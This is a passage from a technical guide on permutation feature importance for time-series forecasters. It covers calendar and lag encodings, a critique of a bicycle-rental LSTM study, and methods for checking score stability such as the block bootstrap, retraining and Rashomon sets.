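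Even without extrapolation, the separate scores of the sine and cosine columns mean little. For example, a linear model's forecast might follow a single daily wave that ranges from 10 above its mean to 10 below. Each column has a variance of 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so the linear-model formula gives each column a score equal to its squared coefficient.

| Time of the daily peak | Sine | Cosine | Both together |
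|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 p.m. | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 p.m. | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Storing the times in a time zone six hours away would swap the first and last rows without changing any forecast. Only the joint score, computed by shuffling both columns in the same order, does not depend on which time counts as hour zero.

One-hot hour columns have the same problem. Shuffling only the 8 a.m. indicator leaves most of the real 8 a.m. rows with no hour and gives some other rows two, so all 24 columns have to be shuffled with the same permutation.

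In a recurrent forecaster, the hours within a window also have to follow one another. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* points out that sampling calendar features independently can put Friday noon directly after Monday midnight. Swapping whole runs between windows avoids this, as does shifting every timestamp in a window by the same amount and recomputing the calendar inputs. Adding seven hours changes the hour, the afternoon flag and the working-hour flag consistently (and the weekday of rows near midnight), while adding three days changes only the weekday and leaves the hour alone. The calendar inputs then describe a real stretch of time. They still contradict the lags, since rush-hour counts may now accompany the inputs for 3 a.m., so the model still has to extrapolate somewhat.

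### When hours, flags and seasonal lags overlap

Suppose demand is a fixed daily profile plus a deviation. The profile has a variance of 1, the deviation has a variance of 0.25, and deviations 24 hours apart have a correlation of 0.6. The best forecast from the hour and lag 24 starts from the profile and adds 0.6 times yesterday's deviation:

$$\hat y_t = p_h + 0.6\,(y_{t-24}-p_h) = 0.4\,p_h + 0.6\,y_{t-24},$$

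where $p_h$ is the profile at hour $h$. Its mean squared error is 0.16. The table shows how much the error rises under three methods.

| Method | Hour | Lag 24 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0.32 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| Shuffling among rows with the same hour | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Refit comparison | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

A model trained without the hour loses only 0.03, because lag 24 also contains the daily profile. A model trained without lag 24 loses 0.09, and one trained with neither input loses 1.09, about nine times the sum of the two separate losses. Nearly all the value of these inputs comes from a daily pattern that either one can supply.

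The ordinary scores depend on how much a particular forecaster relies on the hour and how much on lag 24. Another forecaster might ignore the hour and predict 0.92 times lag 24. Its error would be 0.19 instead of 0.16, but the hour would score 0 and lag 24 would score 2.12. The hour can therefore have very different scores in two networks with similar accuracy.

To measure what lag 24 adds beyond the time of day, the analyst can shuffle it only among rows with the same hour. An 8 a.m. value is then replaced only by another 8 a.m. value, which preserves the daily profile and removes only yesterday's deviation from it. In the example, this lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.18, which is twice the loss from refitting. For a recurrent network, the analyst swaps runs only between windows that end at the same hour. If working days and weekends have different profiles, the groups should also match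 on day of the week. This requires more data, because a test period of 5,200 hours has about 217 rows for each hour of the day but only 31 for each hour of the week.

Shuffling only among rows from the same hour gives every input that depends only on the hour a score of exactly zero. An afternoon flag, for example, has the same value in all rows from 3 p.m., so shuffling among them changes nothing. The network may still use the flag. If the afternoon means noon to midnight, the flag has a correlation of −0.90 with the sine of the hour, and the network can learn to rely on either. It is impossible to tell which one it uses from real rows, because the two are always consistent. The useful score is therefore the joint score for all the time-of-day inputs.

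Studies often report separate scores for inputs that carry the same seasonal information. In *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025), lag 12 and the sine and cosine of the month have some of the highest permutation scores in a boosted-tree model of monthly airline passengers. All three inputs contain the yearly pattern, so no single score measures how much the model relies on season as a whole.

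*Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* measured the overlap between calendar inputs and price lags by adding lags to a boosted-tree model of hourly electricity prices in Texas. The added inputs were the prices 24, 48, 72, 168 and 336 hours earlier, and some rolling statistics. In normal hours, the calendar inputs' share of the total permutation score fell by 58%, while the share of electricity load fell by 68% and that of the weather by 42%. Adding any strong input shrinks the shares of the others, so these figures are weak evidence that the lags replaced the calendar. During price spikes, the calendar's share fell by 89%, while the shares of load and weather rose by about a fifth. Dilution alone would have lowered all three. But the test year had only 112 spike hours, and adding the lags made the spike forecasts worse.

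### Holidays and other rare flags

A flag that is 1 in a fraction $q$ of rows has a variance of $q(1-q)$. In a linear model with coefficient $b$, its score is therefore

$$S = 2b^2 q(1-q).$$

If holidays make up 3% of the rows, a holiday flag with coefficient $b$ scores $0.058b^2$. An afternoon flag with the same coefficient equals 1 in half of the rows and scores $0.5b^2$, almost nine times as much, although both flags change the forecast equally when they apply. Half of the holiday flag's score comes from ordinary days, because the shuffle removes the flag from 2.9% of the rows, which are holidays, and adds it to another 2.9%, which are ordinary days.

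A more informative score is the rise in error on real holidays when the analyst switches the flag off. In the linear model, this rise is $b^2$. The number of holidays is a better sample size to report with it than the number of rows, since the 24 hours of one Christmas Day are hardly independent evidence. If the test period contains no holidays, shuffling the flag changes nothing, so its score is zero regardless of what the network learned.

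A holiday input can improve forecasts greatly on some days and still barely change the average error over all days. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, gave four pretrained forecasters the same calendar information in seven encodings. Such inputs are optional in these models, so one can be withheld without retraining. The errors below are for Google's TimesFM-3, forecasting 2012 one day at a time on the Washington bicycle data. They are divided by the typical error of repeating the value from a week earlier.

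| Calendar inputs | All days | Holidays | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 1.274 | 0.747 |
| Sine and cosine pairs, holiday flag | 0.772 | 1.221 | 0.755 |
| Average profile, holidays as Sundays | 0.746 | 0.945 | 0.739 |

The input in the last row is the average of past values at the same hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays. It cut the error on holidays by 26% but the error over all days by less than 3%, because only 13 of the 366 days were holidays. Across the nine datasets in the study, the same input cut TimesFM-3's holiday error by 53% and its overall error by 4%.

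The pairs and the flag made the bicycle forecasts slightly worse overall, even though they helped on holidays. Other models responded differently to the same encodings. Averaged over the nine datasets, TiRex-2's holiday error was 2.16 without calendar inputs, 2.22 with the pairs and flag, and 1.23 with the average profile. A low score for a holiday flag in TiRex-2 would therefore show only that the model makes poor use of flags. The average profile also has a drawback for scoring, because it consists of past values of the series and shuffling it removes information about the level of demand as well as the calendar.

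Kreusel and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the forecasts among the inputs, separately for holidays and other days. For two of the encodings, the calendar inputs accounted for 20% to 34% of the total on holidays and at most 14% on other days. Permutation scores could be split by type of day in the same way.

Flags can also overlap completely. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) page, the working-day flag in the bicycle data is 1 on days that are neither weekends nor holidays. A Monday on which it is 0 must be a holiday, so the weekday and the working-day flag together identify every holiday that falls between Monday and Friday. Switching off only the holiday flag leaves that information in place and creates a day that is not a working day, a holiday or a weekend. The analyst has to change both flags to remove the holiday.

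### Trend inputs

A trend input is usually a number that rises by the same amount at every step. Let it run from 0 to 1 over the whole record, and let a linear forecaster multiply it by $b$. Evenly spread values over a range of length $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$. Shuffling over the whole record therefore gives a score of

$$2b^2 \times \frac{1}{12} = 0.167b^2.$$

If the test period is the last 30% of the record, the values run only from 0.7 to 1, and the score is

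$$2b^2 \times \frac{0.3^2}{12} = 0.015b^2,$$

which is 9% of the first. The coefficient is the same, but a shuffle within the test period can move a row by at most 30% of the record.

A refit comparison can give a completely different result on the same test period. Suppose the trend is the only input. A model trained without it on the first 70% of the record always predicts the average of that period, $0.35b$, and its error on the test period rises by

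$$b^2\left(\frac{0.3^2}{12} + (0.85-0.35)^2\right) = 0.258b^2.$$

This is 17 times the permutation score. It is larger because shuffling within the test period keeps the average level of the forecasts correct, while removing the input leaves them at the level of an earlier time. To test whether a network uses the trend to set the level, an analyst can replace the trend values with values from the training period and leave everything else unchanged. In the linear example, that raises the error by $0.298b^2$.

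Recent lags remove most of this difference. If hourly rentals rise by 100 over two years, they rise by about 0.006 from one hour to the next, so lag 1 contains nearly the whole level. A one-step forecaster with lag 1 therefore has little use for a trend input, even if the series has a strong trend. Without lags, the position in time is much more useful. Hoo and colleagues' model has no lags, and among the combinations of time inputs they tested, it forecast best with a running index, calendar inputs and automatically detected cycles together.

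That model also illustrates a limit of trend scores. It was pretrained to interpolate, so it does not extend a trend beyond the range of values it has observed. In a chronological split, every trend value in the test period is higher than every value in training. If a network's forecasts stop responding to the trend above the training range, the trend scores zero in the test period even if the network relied on it throughout the training period.

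### The bicycle-rental study

Petneházi's study brings all of these inputs together. He forecast the hourly number of rentals from Capital Bikeshare in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. He left out the weather data and used only inputs that he could derive from the date or from past rentals:

- sine and cosine pairs for the season, month, week of the year, day of the week and hour;
- flags for afternoon, working hour, working day, holiday, start of month and start of quarter;
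- lags 1, 2, 3, 24, 48 and 168;
- a trend variable.

Each network had one layer of 32 LSTM or GRU units and a single linear output. It received windows of 16 hourly steps and forecast the next hour. Petneházi used dropout to limit overfitting, randomly switching off half of the non-recurrent connections at a time during training. He did not tune the settings.

He drew 50 bootstrap samples from the windows in the first 70% of the record. As with the rows for each tree in a random forest, he sampled with replacement, which left out about 37% of the windows each time. He trained one network on each sample and averaged the 50 forecasts. The last 30% of the record served as the test period, with these results for the averaged forecasts:

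| Measure | LSTM, one step | GRU, one step | LSTM, several steps | GRU, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 45.7 | 48.1 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 30.2 | 31.2 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| R-squared | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mean directional accuracy | 87% | 87% | 76% | 77% |

Averaging improved accuracy, as single LSTMs had a root mean squared error of 49.5 at one step and 103.3 over several. The study has no simple benchmark, such as repeating the rentals from the previous hour or the same hour a week earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy required a neural network.

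Petneházi computed permutation scores by shuffling each of the 23 columns separately and measuring how much accuracy the one-step forecasts lost. He measured accuracy by R-squared and by mean directional accuracy, each on both the windows left out of the bootstrap samples and the later test period, which gave four versions of every score. Where several columns encoded the same kind of information, he used the highest score among them as the group's score. He then averaged the four versions. The LSTM's scores add up to 1, apart from rounding.

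| Input or group | Mean score | Standard deviation over the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent lags (1, 2, 3) | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Hour | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Afternoon | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Working hour | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Working day | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Distant lags (24, 48, 168) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Season, month, week of year, day of week | 0.01 each | 0.00 |
| Holiday, month start, quarter start, trend | 0.00 each | 0.00 |

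Petneházi concludes that recent rentals matter most, especially for forecasting values rather than directions, and that inputs describing the time of day also matter. The order of the inputs was almost the same for the GRU. He remarks that the trend seemed unimportant, although he saw while building the models that it could improve the forecasts.

### Testing the bicycle scores

The criticisms below are an analysis of the study's method and do not come from Petneházi's paper.

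The trend's score of zero is compatible with the improvement he noticed while building the model, because, as the linear example showed, leaving an input out can give very different results from shuffling it within the last 30% of a record. The trend's narrow range in the test period cannot fully explain the zero. Two of the four versions used left-out windows from the first 70% of the record, where the trend has 49% of its full variance, and the average still rounded to zero. The recent lags are a more likely reason, since they supply the level in every version. The trend may have been more useful for forecasts several steps ahead, in which the network's own predictions replace the recent lags and can drift, but he scored only one-step forecasts. He gives no figures for the improvement, so it may also have been chance.

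The distant lags probably score low for a similar reason. The previous day's rentals add less information when the previous hour's are available. Shuffling lag 24 also leaves the daily pattern intact in lag 48, lag 168 and the hour inputs. The ranking could change in a multi-step forecast, because lag 24 is a real observation for the first 24 steps, while lag 1 is a prediction after the first step. Petneházi suggests investigating whether different horizons need different inputs.

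The three recent lags are copies of the same measurements, so when he shuffled one column, the other two still contained nearly all of its true values and contradicted the shuffled ones. The intact copies tend to lower the score and the contradictions tend to raise it, so 0.51 could be too high or too low. He does not say whether he shuffled the columns before or after cutting the windows, which could also change the scores considerably.

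Taking the highest score in a group makes comparisons between groups uneven. In the linear example with a single daily wave, the higher of the sine and cosine scores ranges from half of the joint score to all of it, depending on the time of the peak. The hour's score of 0.19 therefore depends partly on when people in Washington ride bicycles. It is also calculated from shuffled sine and cosine pairs, most of which match no hour. The rule also does not account for overlap between groups. The hour, afternoon and working-hour inputs all describe the time of day, and shuffling one leaves the others intact, so their joint score could be above or below the sum of their separate scores, 0.37. The season, month and week of the year all describe the yearly cycle, so their three scores of 0.01 do not show that the cycle is unimportant.

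The formula for the pairs may contain an error. Petneházi divides each value by the highest value in its column:

$$\tilde x = \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\max(x)}\right),$$

and likewise for the cosine. If the hours run from 1 to 24, this is correct. But the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists them as 0 to 23. Dividing by 23 turns hour 23 into a full circle, so 11 p.m. and midnight become the same point. Petneházi prepared the data with pandas, a Python library that numbers the weekdays from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. If he used those numbers, Sunday and Monday are also identical in the weekday pair. Months numbered from 1 to 12 are unaffected.

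The same formula is in current software. Feature-engine's *CyclicalFeatures* documentation applies it to the bicycle data and shows that the program divides the hour by 23 and the weekday by 6 unless the user sets the periods. The documentation suggests that this probably makes little difference to a model's performance. The detailed algorithm of Hoo and colleagues also subtracts one from each period, and their model forecasts well. The error may still affect permutation scores more than accuracy, because a network can use other inputs to tell the merged hours and days apart. An afternoon flag separates 11 p.m. from midnight, and the working-day flag separates most Mondays from Sundays. Some of the importance of these two flags, 0.10 and 0.07 respectively, may come from separating these pairs.

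The zeros for the rarest flags are weak evidence because the test period, from about the end of May to December 2012, contains only two quarter starts and six or seven federal holidays. The working-day flag also reveals the holidays, and a few hours into a holiday, the recent lags reflect the missing commuters.

The windows left out of the bootstrap sample are less independent of the training data than they appear. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, and about 86% of left-out windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the sample. Scores on left-out windows are closer to training scores than to scores on new data. Averaging them with the test scores, and averaging drops in R-squared with drops in directional accuracy, produces a number with no clear unit.

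It is plausible that a one-step forecaster relies heavily on the last few hours, and this broad result probably holds despite these objections. The importance ranking of the remaining inputs is much less certain. A better test on the same networks would shuffle the inputs in five groups, keeping the values within each group together: recent lags, distant lags, time of day, type of day, and time of year with the trend. It would then shuffle the distant lags again, only among windows that end at the same hour of the week, and repeat everything for forecasts 24 steps ahead.

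## Checking whether a score is stable

The standard deviations in the bicycle study measure the spread across four versions of each score, calculated with different error measures and data. They do not show how much a score would change with another test period or another trained network. A permutation score can vary for four reasons, and each needs its own check.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
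|---|---|
| The random order of the shuffle | Repeat the shuffle |
| The finite test period | Resample the test period in blocks |
| The training run | Retrain with new random seeds |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Compare the scores of different models with similar errors |

### Why more shuffles are not enough

Suppose a linear forecaster has one input, such as temperature, with a coefficient $b$ of 1. The input and the forecast errors each have a variance of 1, so the outcome has a variance of 2, and the permutation score is 2. The test period has 5,000 hours. The score differs between shuffles because the shuffled values happen to correlate slightly with the outcomes. Its standard deviation is

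$$\frac{2|b|\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{2\times 1\times 1.41}{\sqrt{4999}} = 0.040,$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the input and the outcome. Averaging 100 shuffles reduces it to 0.004.

The score would also differ in another test period of the same length, mainly because temperature would vary more or less. If temperature is normally distributed, with an autocorrelation of 0.95 at lag 1 that fades geometrically, the score's standard deviation between test periods is 0.179. Increasing the number of shuffles from one to 100 then reduces the total uncertainty only from 0.183 to 0.179. With 100 shuffles, an error bar based only on the spread between shuffles would be about 45 times too short.

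If an analyst averages the scores of $M$ networks, with $K$ shuffles each, the variance of the result is roughly

$$V_{\text{period}} + \frac{V_{\text{training}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{shuffle}}}{MK}.$$

The number of shuffles affects only the last term. The formula omits the choice among equally accurate models because that choice is not a random draw whose effect can be removed by averaging.

Published error bars often show only how much a score varies between shuffles. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles to score the inputs of a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM. Mean temperature at lag 1 accounts for about 19% of the relative importance, nearly twice as much as the next input, and its error bar is much wider than the others. The paper suggests that the model's reliance on this input varies across regions and age groups.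 But the bars show variation between shuffles, which grows with the coefficient in the formula above, so the most important input would probably have the widest bar even if the model relied on it equally in every region and age group. Scoring each region separately would show whether the reliance varies by region.

A t-test over repeated shuffles can find a feature's score significant without showing that the score would recur on other series. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, trained a network to weight 14 forecasting methods using features of each series, including 32 from an LSTM. They shuffled each feature five times and used t-tests to find significant scores. Shuffling even the most important features raised the error by only 0.004, from 0.830. With enough shuffles, any nonzero rise becomes significant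 in such a test. They also remark that several networks trained during development relied on many of the same LSTM features, which is better evidence of stability, although they give no figures.

### How far the sample shrinks

The usual standard error of an average, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, assumes that every row adds new information. Rows of a time series add less because consecutive 16-hour windows share 15 hours, the inputs change slowly, and a forecaster that is wrong at 3 p.m. is often wrong in the same way at 4 p.m.

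What counts is the autocorrelation of the row-by-row rises in error, meaning each row's error after shuffling minus its original error. If $\rho_k$ is their autocorrelation at lag $k$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}.$$

If the autocorrelation is $r$ at lag 1 and fades geometrically, this equals $n(1-r)/(1+r)$. For 5,000 rows it gives the following.

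| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Effective sample size | Increase in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 1,667 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 556 | 3 times |
| 0.95 | 128 | 6.2 times |

Forecasts several steps ahead have autocorrelated errors even if the forecaster is as good as possible. Suppose a forecaster predicts 24 hours ahead, every hour, for a series whose hourly changes are independent and normally distributed. Each error is the sum of 24 changes, and consecutive errors share 23 of them. The average squared error over 5,000 such forecasts is as precise as an average over about 312 forecasts with independent errors.

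### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result many times. Resampling single rows would treat them as independent, so the block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive rows.

1. Cut the test period into windows, and keep each window together with its outcome. (Resampling first would create windows that straddle a join.)
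2. Choose a block length $L$.
3. Draw starting points at random, with replacement, and take the $L$ consecutive windows from each, until the new sample has as many windows as the original.
4. Compute the permutation score on this sample, shuffling the input within it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

Using the same blocks for every input also shows how stable the ranking is. If lag 24 scores higher than the hour in only 60% of the samples, their order is uncertain.

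A block should be longer than the time over which the row-by-row rises stay correlated, and at least as long as the window and the horizon. It should also contain complete seasonal cycles. But the test period must still contain many blocks, or the interval itself becomes unreliable. In the temperature example, where the correct standard error is 0.179, blocks of different lengths would on average give about these results:

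| Block length | Blocks in 5,000 hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 day | 208 | 0.14 |
| 1 week | 30 | 0.17 |

For hourly data with daily and weekly cycles, one-week blocks are a reasonable first choice. If the interval widens considerably with two-week blocks, the one-week blocks were too short.

Storing each row's rise in error once and resampling the stored numbers requires no further runs of the network, but it leaves the pool of replacement values unchanged. In the temperature example, this method would give a standard error of 0.09 even with long blocks, about half the correct value.

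Short test periods limit the block bootstrap. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) uses it to put 95% intervals around the importance of inputs in models that estimate Singapore's current GDP growth. The evaluation covers the 26 quarters from early 2017 to mid-2023, which would give only six or seven one-year blocks. Resampling also can't add events that the test period lacks, such as a holiday or a recession.

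### Time shifts

Alternatively, an analyst who only needs to know whether an input matters at all can shift its series in time. The analyst applies every possible wrap-around shift and records the forecaster's error each time. The p-value is the share of alignments, including the original, whose error is no higher than the error for the original alignment.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of this kind keep the rate of false positives close to the chosen level without assuming independent observations. The proof instead assumes that each series is stationary, that dependence within it fades over time and that changing a short stretch of data hardly affects the test statistic. It also adds a small safety margin to the statistic, which made no noticeable difference in simulations. In series of 100 steps, the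 test worked well when dependence faded quickly and the statistic did not depend heavily on a few values.

Seasonal inputs are not stationary in this sense, because a shift of five hours also puts the input at the wrong time of day. Shifting only by whole weeks avoids this, but a test period of 5,000 hours contains only 29 full weeks, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/29, or 0.034. The test's null hypothesis is that the input is unrelated to everything else, so a low p-value is not evidence that the input adds anything to the other inputs. Unlike the bootstrap, the test also does not give an interval for the score.

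### Retraining the network

An analyst can train perhaps ten networks on the same data with different random seeds, then compute a feature's importance score for each network using the same windows and the same shuffles. The standard deviation of the ten scores estimates how much the score varies between training runs.

Whether this variation is an error depends on the question. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model importance, which describes one trained model, from learner importance, which describes the models that a training method produces. If a utility uses one LSTM, that network's score is correct even if nine others score differently. But a claim that LSTMs trained on these data rely on temperature requires scores from several networks. The profiles in *TempShap* come from single training runs, so they support only claims about those particular models.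 If the utility averages the forecasts of several networks, the analyst should score the averaged forecasts, because averaging the networks' separate scores gives a different result.

Ali and colleagues scored one training run per fold, so the spread of their scores across folds combines the effects of the test period, the training data and the training run. Scoring several networks trained on the same fold would isolate the effect of the training run.

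### The range over equally accurate models

New seeds produce networks with the same design and training settings, which may all rely on the same inputs. Other models could forecast as well in a different way. Fisher and colleagues call the collection of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all LSTMs of a given size, and $E(f)$ the expected error of model $f$. The analyst chooses a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, ideally in advance or on separate data, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The set is

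$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{f\in\mathcal F : E(f)\le E(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}.$$

Model class reliance is the range of an input's scores over this set:

$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)} S_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)} S_j(f)\Bigr].$$

Model class reliance is the range of an input's importance scores across all the accurate models in a class. Fisher and colleagues define it with ratios, but differences work the same way. If the maximum is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the input, and one can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the minimum is high, every accurate model in the class needs the input.

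For example, suppose hourly demand is a fixed daily profile with a variance of 100, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster copies lag 24 and another copies lag 168. Both have a mean squared error of 2 and an R-squared of 0.98. The first has a score of 200 for lag 24 and 0 for lag 168, and these scores are reversed for the second.

A forecaster can also mix the lags, giving lag 24 a weight $w$ and lag 168 a weight $1-w$. Its error is

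$$1 + w^2 + (1-w)^2,$$

and its scores are $200w^2$ for lag 24 and $200(1-w)^2$ for lag 168. The best mixture has equal weights, an error of 1.5 and a score of 50 for each lag. With a tolerance of 0.5, the set contains every mixture, and either lag can score anything from 0 to 200. Even a tolerance of 0.1 leaves a range from 15 to 105. But the joint score of the two lags is 200 for every mixture. The data determine how much a good forecaster of this kind relies on the daily pattern, but not which lag it uses.

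*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends the idea by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its scores for all the inputs. In this example, the points would form a curve from (200, 0) through (50, 50) to (0, 200), which shows a trade-off that two separate ranges would not show.

The range is hard to compute for neural networks. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree in a class and finds the minimum and maximum scores, but nobody can list all good LSTMs. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem, since even finding the network with the lowest error is unsolved. An analyst can train networks with different designs, settings and sets of inputs, keep those within the tolerance and report the range of their scores. The true range is at least as wide as the reported one, apart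 from estimation error.

Refitting the network without an input can sometimes establish the lower end of the range. If the refitted network is still within the tolerance, some accurate forecaster does not use that input, and the minimum score cannot be above zero. The range also depends on the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that existing importance measures computed over sets of similarly accurate models are unstable, so the stability of the range should also be checked with a block bootstrap.

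### Intervals and tests in xplainfi

The R package xplainfi offers three main kinds of statistical inference.

| Option | What it assesses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nadeau-Bengio correction | The average score of models trained on repeated random subsamples | Widens the interval because the subsamples share rows |
| Conditional predictive impact | The conditional score | Compares each row's error with the real input and with an artificial copy |
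| Test by Lei and colleagues | The refit comparison | Compares each row's error with and without the input |

For $J$ subsamples, the correction replaces the factor $1/J$ in the variance of the average with $1/J + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. With 15 subsamples that each use two thirds of the rows for training, this makes the interval 2.9 times as wide. The method assumes normally distributed scores, and Burk and colleagues describe its coverage as improved but imperfect.

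In one example, the outcome is twice input 1 plus input 3 plus noise. Input 2 has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with input 1, and input 4 is pure noise. With boosted trees, the ordinary permutation score of input 2, measured by R-squared, was 0.001, with a corrected interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. This score is significant because the trees did rely on input 2 slightly, but it is negligible next to 1.62 for input 1. Input 2 had no significant effect in the conditional test, which was applied to a random forest (p = 0.11).

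The refit test gave the pure noise input a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³. Removing that input did make the forest slightly worse, probably because the software by default considers two inputs at each split when there are four, but only one when there are three. A tiny p-value in a refit test can therefore reflect a difference in how the two models were built.

T-tests on conditional and refit scores also fail for inputs that have no effect, because of the vanishing variance that Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe. The average score then need not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. For example, a linear regression trained on 5,000 rows and tested on another 5,000 may give an irrelevant input a small coefficient by chance. This makes it worse than a model without the input, by about 1/5,000 of the noise variance on average. But the two models' forecasts are almost identical,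 so the standard error of the difference is also only a few ten-thousandths of the noise variance. With ten times as many rows for training and testing, both numbers shrink tenfold, so their ratio, which the t-test relies on, is still not centred on zero. The test is too cautious in this case, but differences in how two networks train can also make it too lenient.

Proposed remedies include evaluating the two models of a refit comparison on separate data, adding a term that artificially increases the variance, and using a Wilcoxon test, which works with ranks. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that using separate data considerably reduces power, so the test misses more real effects. Burk and colleagues use a t-test in their example of the conditional test, so its p-values for irrelevant inputs may be unreliable.

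Burk and colleagues did not offer intervals for Shapley-based scores because nobody had established how often such intervals would contain the true value. Gnasso (2026) has since derived intervals for the conditional version in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. In simulations with 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The theory does not hold when the true importance is exactly zero, although the test for nonzero importance still had about the right rate of false positives in the simulations.

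Almost all of these guarantees assume independent observations, including Fisher and colleagues' bounds on model class reliance, the proofs by Gnasso and by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, and the row-by-row tests in xplainfi. Only the time-shift test of Liang and colleagues allows for autocorrelation. The random subsamples also put neighbouring hours into both training and test data. For a forecaster, chronological splits and a standard error from a block bootstrap are safer, though they do not fix the t-test for irrelevant inputs.

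### Changes of regime

A block bootstrap describes variation between periods that resemble the test period. If the series changes regime, the score can move much further while the network stays the same. Suppose a linear forecaster learned a coefficient $b$, but in the test period the input's real effect is $b^*$. If the input is unrelated to the rest of the error, the linear-model formula becomes

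$$S = 2b^2\,\text{Var}(x) + 2b(b^*-b)\,\text{Var}(x) = 2\,b\,b^*\,\text{Var}(x).$$

With $b = 1$ and an input variance of 1, the score is 2. If the effect falls to half, the score falls to 1. If the input's variance also quadruples, as a fuel price's might in a crisis, the score rises to 4, although the input now has a weaker effect on the outcome. It is therefore worth reporting the input's variance in each period next to its score.

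Attolico reports importance separately for the periods before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and for the whole record with and without the pandemic. For the GRU, the scores are integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to the inputs as they move from a baseline to their real values, but the same division works for permutation scores. The shuffle should take replacements from the same period. Otherwise, the score for a calm period will depend partly on values from the crisis.

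### Changes with the horizon

Inputs also gain or lose importance as the forecast horizon lengthens. In *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) forecast the price that British electricity traders pay for deviating from their contracts. They computed permutation scores separately for three lead times, with 100 shuffles per input. They also trained models with and without data on recent trades. The table shows how much each model reduced the error of a linear benchmark without trade data.

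| Model | 15.5 minutes ahead | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with trade data | 20.4% | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Flexible, without trade data | 18.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Flexible, with trade data | 20.2% | 16.6% | 9.6% |

For the linear model, the value of the trade data fell by two thirds between the shortest and longest lead times. For the flexible model, it never exceeded 1.7 percentage points, because that model could get much of the same information from public data. These results come from comparing refitted models rather than from permutation, but they show that any claim about the data's importance should specify both the lead time and the model.

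Weather forecasts show similar shifts. *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons* (2025) scores the inputs of a neural network that forecasts one, three and six hours ahead. The network combines weather station measurements with the output of two physical weather models. At one hour, its error was 6.2% lower than that of repeating the last measurement, and at six hours it was 45% lower. Wind inputs from the global weather model also became more important between one and six hours. The paper subtracts the shuffled error from the original one, so a score is negative when shuffling increases the error. A reader has to check the sign before comparing these scores with those from other studies.

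Some changes in scores may reflect importance shifting between inputs that carry similar information. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) compares scores at lead times of 24, 72 and 120 hours. The shares of three leading variables changed substantially, but their total stayed within about one percentage point of 61.8%. A joint score for the three would test whether the network's reliance on them as a group is that stable.

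*TempShap* ranks the inputs by their total importance up to each step of the forecast horizon, then finds the step after which this ranking stays close to the final one. For one LSTM, that was step 16, so scores from only the first few steps would have given a different order.

### What to report

A trustworthy report of permutation scores states:

- the forecaster's error and the error of a simple benchmark on the same test period;
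- the error measure, the shuffling scheme and the inputs shuffled together;
- the dates of the test period, the number of forecasts and any unusual events in it;
- the number of shuffles, and an interval from a block bootstrap with its block length;
- the number of networks trained and the spread of their scores;
- the scores of other models with similar accuracy, and the tolerance used to select them;
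- separate scores for each horizon and for periods in which the series behaved differently.

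## What a score says about the process behind the series

Even a stable score describes only the forecasting models. An analyst who finds that temperature has a high score usually wants to conclude something about the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produced the demand series. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which such a conclusion follows. For ordinary permutation, they are so strict that a time series will hardly ever meet them.

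### Association alone and given the other inputs

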